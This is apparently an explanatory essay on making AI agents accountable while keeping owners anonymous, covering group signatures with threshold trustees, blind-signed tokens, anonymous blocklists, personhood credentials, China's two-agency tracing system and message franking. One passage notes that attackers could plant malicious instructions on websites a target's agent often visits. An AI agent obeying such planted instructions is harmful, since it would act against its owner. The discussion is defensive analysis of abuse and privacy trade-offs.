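*Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) sets out the guarantees such a scheme should provide. Only the opener can identify the signer, no member can make a valid signature that the opener can't trace, and no signature can open to two different people. The opener must also supply a proof that others can check, so it can't accuse a member without evidence. These guarantees depend on the exact design. *On the Security of Dynamic Group Signatures* describes a weakness that lets a dishonest member forge proof of having signed somebody else's message. An offender could exploit this by paying another member to take the blame.

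The opener still has great power, so designers can split its key among several trustees. The usual method uses the fact that three points determine a parabola. If the secret key is 7, the designer picks two random numbers, such as 2 and 3, and writes f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x². The five trustees receive f(1) to f(5), which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three can work out the parabola's value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two trustees can't do this, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points.

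Real keys are enormous, and the arithmetic uses remainders so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. The trustees don't need to reassemble the key, which would let whoever did so open every signature. Each uses their share to partly decrypt one signature, and three partial results together reveal one member number. Ghadafi's *Efficient Distributed Tag-Based Encryption and its Application to Group Signatures* gives a version in which every tracing manager must take part, and notes that a version requiring only some of them follows easily.

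If each trustee independently had a 5% chance of agreeing to an improper request, at least three of the five would agree only about 0.12% of the time. A legitimate request could still be approved if any two trustees were absent.

### Harassment on a forum

Suppose Ruth helps run an online forum for bereaved people. The forum accepts agents because some members find typing hard, but the agents must sign their posts with a group signature. To join the group, each owner showed a passport to a registry that has thousands of members.

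Threatening replies appear under several people's posts. The forum's software has verified the signatures, so Ruth knows that members' agents wrote the replies and that nobody has altered them. She doesn't know whose agents wrote them, or even whether one agent wrote them all, because an ordinary group signature hides both.

She sends the five trustees twelve signed replies and the posts those replies answered. The trustees check the signatures and compare each reply with a published rule that allows them to open threats of violence. They have to judge each reply separately, because opening all twelve could unmask someone who had done nothing to justify it. Eleven are clear threats, but the twelfth is only rude and may come from somebody else. Three trustees vote to open the eleven, and all of them contain the same member number.

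The trustees give the number to the registry, which finds the member's name, cancels the member's key and passes the name to the police. Ruth never learns the name. The trustees, who have read the threats, aren't told it either, and the registry isn't shown the threats. Only the police get both, and they may still discover that a thief had taken over the agent.

Ruth could have acted sooner if she had known that the replies came from one agent. Some group signatures are linkable, so anyone can see when the same member has signed twice. But *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) notes that opening one of these signatures effectively names the signer of all the linked messages. If a member made one threat after three years on the forum, opening that signature would also attach his real name to every post about his late wife. Making signatures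 linkable only within a single day would reduce the exposure, but the signatures would then no longer link an offender's messages from different days.

### Excluding people without naming them

Ruth might be satisfied if the harassment stopped, even if nobody learned who was behind it. Several schemes could stop it without giving anyone the power to reveal names.

Anonymous tokens limit how often someone can act. An issuer might give each person twenty tokens a day, and a forum would require one per post and reject reused tokens. The issuer uses a blind signature, which means it signs a number it can't see, so it can't recognise the tokens later.

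In a toy example, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33. The issuer's secret power is 7 and its public power is 3. The engineer picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. He multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer. The issuer raises it to the secret power (7⁷), which leaves 28, and sends that back. The engineer divides 28 by his random 2 to get 14, the issuer's signature on 5. The forum can check the signature by raising it to the public power (14³), which leaves 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't recognise either 5 or 14 when he spends the token.

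*STAR* (2026), a rate limiter that uses secure enclaves, is intended for AI services, among other uses. It would let a company cap the number of requests each person makes to a health chatbot without linking those requests together. This stops someone from flooding a service, but a person with twenty tokens could still send twenty threats, and Mark's courtship of Ruth would have stayed within any reasonable limit.

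A blocklist can exclude an offender after a complaint. In Nymble, a scheme for users of anonymity networks, a visitor shows the site a different ticket each time. If the visitor misbehaves, the site sends the ticket from that visit to a manager and gets back a key. The site can use the key to recognise the same person's later tickets for a limited period, such as the rest of the day. The visitor's earlier visits remain unlinkable, and the site never learns a name or a network address.

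Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed credentials that let someone prove to an online service that they are a real person without disclosing anything else. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. If the credential also produces a fixed pseudonym for each service, a service can recognise someone it has banned, while other services see unrelated pseudonyms. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI closed the shooter's account but missed her second one. Such a credential would have let OpenAI detect her return without knowing her name, but everyone else would also have needed a credential to open an account.

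Porcelli designs a similar system using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer their residents. A person's wallet shows an official identity record to one registered issuer, which returns a limited number of blind-signed tokens. The person's browser spends a token at each site that asks for one. People may also let a program spend some of their tokens, so the site learns only that a person is behind the visitor, not whether the visitor is an agent. In this version the site gets no pseudonym, so it can't ban anyone for long. A more advanced version would give each person one pseudonym per site for a set period, and a ban might lapse when the pseudonym changed.

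| Scheme | Detection | Linking | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier that doesn't name the owner | No | Yes, for one agent | Only with the provider's help |
| Delegation token | No | Yes, through the user's account | As far as the account |
| Group signature with trustees | No | Not until the trustees open it | Yes, to a registered member |
| Anonymous tokens | Only of excessive use | No | No, it only limits activity |
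| Anonymous blocklist | No | Of later visits, after a complaint | No, it stops at exclusion |
| Personhood credential with one pseudonym per site | No | Yes, within that site | No, it stops at exclusion |

None of these schemes detects misuse other than excessive use. The victim, a moderator or the victim's bank has to notice the rest. Excluding the user may be enough for spam or insults, but it does little for Ruth after her savings have gone, because she needs somebody to sue or prosecute to recover the money.

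### Two agencies of one state

A system in China comes closest to conditional naming on a national scale. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), who work for the company and state bodies involved, describe it in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and gives the State Information Center (SIC), a government data agency, only a reference number. SIC links the number to the person's agents without learning the person's name. Websites receive a credential proving that the agent belongs to a verified person.

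To identify someone, a legal authority first orders SIC to hand over the reference number for an agent, then orders the ministry to match it to a name. A leak at either agency would expose only half of the link. Websites never hold the name, so they can't sell or lose it. But a victim can't find out who harmed them unless the authorities agree to trace the agent, and He and colleagues accept this so that businesses don't get names.

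The paper also acknowledges the design's limits. Both agencies belong to the same state, and nothing technical prevents the government from ordering them to cooperate, even to identify every user at once. The ministry also runs China's police, so the investigators requesting a trace may work for the organisation that holds the names. Nobody tells the person afterwards. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can combine the two logs, because anyone able to do so could also identify people. The paper advises "do not deploy escrow here" where courts can't restrain the authorities, but leaves open whether that applies to China.

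A scheme with five trustees would resist abuse better than one with two agencies if the trustees were independent. He and colleagues concede that requiring several parties' keys resists abuse better than their own scheme does, but they expect that in practice the state would appoint those parties too. The 0.12% figure for improper openings assumed that the trustees decide separately, but a court order addressed to all of them would make their number almost irrelevant.

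The trustees could live in different countries, so that no single court had power over three of them. That would help a dissident, but it could leave Ruth waiting while trustees in three legal systems consider a British police request. Trustees who refuse an order from a court that has power over them risk fines or prison.

The reasons for opening signatures may also multiply. Trustees might start with threats of violence, and a legislature might later add fraud, then copyright infringement, then insulting an official. Something similar happened in the EU, where the top court allowed the retention of internet addresses for serious crime in 2020 and for ordinary crime in 2024. Some group signature schemes require the opener to get separate permission for each message, which would prevent mass opening as long as whoever gives permission keeps to the original rules. He et al. recommend independent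 oversight, expiry dates for tracing powers and published statistics. The statistics would at least let outsiders see whether openings were increasing.

### The dispute over encrypted messages

Governments and computer scientists have argued about a similar arrangement for more than thirty years. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while two federal agencies each kept half of the key. With a warrant, investigators could combine the halves and listen. Critics attacked the plan, few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned it within a few years. Governments have since proposed other forms of "exceptional access", which would let the authorities, but no other outsiders, read encrypted messages.

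Abelson and other computer scientists argued in 1997 and 2015 against storing keys for government access. They warned that a store of keys attracts the best-equipped attackers, that the extra machinery adds security flaws, and that once one government has access, others will demand it. Splitting the records between agencies removes the single target, according to He and colleagues. They claim to answer the objection about extra machinery only in part, and they don't claim to answer the one about other governments. However, the Clipper chip's keys were also split between two agencies, and this did not reassure the critics.

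Conditional naming is less dangerous than exceptional access in one way, because nobody has to weaken the encryption of private conversations. The forum already has the threatening messages, so the trustees reveal only who wrote them. But anyone who obtained three trustees' shares and the registry's list of members could name the author of every signature the group has made. Attackers do target systems built for the police. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into phone companies and copied some information subject to wiretap requests.

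Other schemes for encrypted messaging act only when a recipient complains. Facebook introduced one, called message franking, in 2016. The sender's app attaches a fingerprint of each message, made with a random key. Facebook can't read the message, but it stamps the fingerprint with the sender, the recipient and the time. If the recipient reports the message, their app sends Facebook the text and the random key, and Facebook checks them against the stamped fingerprint. This prevents recipients from faking messages and senders from denying what they sent, while messages that nobody reports stay private.

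This would have helped Ruth after Mark moved her to an encrypted app, where the provider's log ends. If the app used franking, she could prove which account told her to send the money. The app's operator would know the account, and perhaps its phone number, without having read anyone else's messages.

Franking identifies only the account that sent the message to the person complaining. In 2019, Tyagi, Miers and Ristenpart proposed a way to trace a forwarded message back to its first sender after a report. Their method could expose someone who starts a dangerous rumour, but also a whistleblower if one hostile reader reports the document. A later scheme, FACTS, reveals the source only after enough people complain. One malicious report is then not enough to expose someone, but an organised group could still supply the complaints, and a fraud with one victim would never reach the threshold. In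 2021, India required large messaging services to be able to identify a message's first sender when the authorities order it. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court, arguing that it would have to trace everyone's messages in advance because it can't know which ones the authorities will ask about.

### Borrowed identities and small groups

In all the schemes that start by checking a real person's identity, an offender can pay or force somebody else to pass the check. Idena used simultaneous online tests to verify that its members were human, but Porcelli recounts that people ended up renting their keys to others who controlled many at once. He and his colleagues expect a similar black market for their own system. It checks each person's identity once and then lets them register any number of agents, so an offender needs to pay or force only one person.

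If each person can have only one identity on a site, somebody who wants 1,000 identities there has to recruit 1,000 people. Spammers might find that too expensive, but the syndicates behind frauds like Mark's already hold hundreds of trafficked workers in their compounds and could use each worker's credentials. Criminals could also steal agent identifiers, as Chan and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper. They add that a stable identifier lets attackers single out a valuable target, for example by planting malicious instructions on the websites the target's agent visits most.

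Anonymity also depends on how many other people could have written a message. The registry in the forum example has thousands of members, but perhaps only thirty use this forum and three post after midnight. Ruth has a one-in-three chance of guessing the author of a late-night message, however good the cryptography is. An agent's actions can also identify its owner, for example after it books a few appointments for the same household.

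The evidence of misuse can be private. Trustees can easily judge a threat, but no single friendly message from Mark would justify opening a signature. Ruth would have to show them three weeks of love letters, including her own replies. Even then, they would find it as hard as the provider's reviewers do to tell Mark from the honest engineer.

Signatures prove what the agent sent but not what provoked it, so a complainant could still leave out their own insults. If everyone on the forum had to sign their posts, the trustees could demand the whole exchange, but they would then read more of everybody's conversation. Someone might also complain just to learn a critic's identity. For example, a company could call a whistleblower's posts harassment, and the trustees would need enough time and independence to recognize the real motive. Having the trustees give names only to the police, never to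 the complainant, would remove much of the incentive for such complaints.

### What works today

| Scheme | State in late 2026 | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed tokens (Privacy Pass) | In use at Cloudflare and Apple | The issuers vouch for a device or a solved puzzle, never for a person |
| Iris-based proof of personhood (World) | About 18 million people verified, by its own count | A choice of enrolment other than one company's scanners |
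| Message franking | In use on Facebook Messenger | A way to find who first wrote a forwarded message |
| China's two-agency system | Built, with a launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 | Holders of the two halves who are independent of the state |
| Personhood credentials as Adler and colleagues proposed them | On paper | Issuers that people trust |
| Group signatures for AI agents, with several trustees | On paper | A registry, trustees, and services that demand the signatures |

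It is unclear whether the Chinese system launched on time. He and colleagues promised to report later how much misuse it found and how often the authorities traced someone, but warned that the government might not let them publish some of the figures.

The mathematics behind group signatures is decades old, and the remaining obstacles are mostly institutional. In 2014, *Fair anonymity for the Tor network* proposed using them on Tor, which hides its users' network addresses, so that sites could deal with abusive visitors without banning every Tor user. Tor has not adopted the idea, partly because services gain little by requiring signatures until many users can make them, and users have no reason to join a registry until services require signatures. Tokens that only limit activity spread more easily because they let honest visitors skip a puzzle.

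Europe may get further because governments are supplying the identity checks. The European Commission has urged member states to offer an age-verification system by the end of 2026. In this system, a provider checks a person once and issues proofs of age that websites can accept without registering with the authorities. Porcelli's tokens would be issued in the same way. From 24 December 2026, new EU rules govern the registration that services need before they can request identity data from a wallet, so it would be impractical for every small forum to request the data directly. A single registered issuer could do it for them, but it can limit each person's tokens only if wallets give that person one fixed pseudonym to use with the issuer. Wallets don't do this yet, so one person could enrol several times and collect tokens meant for several people.
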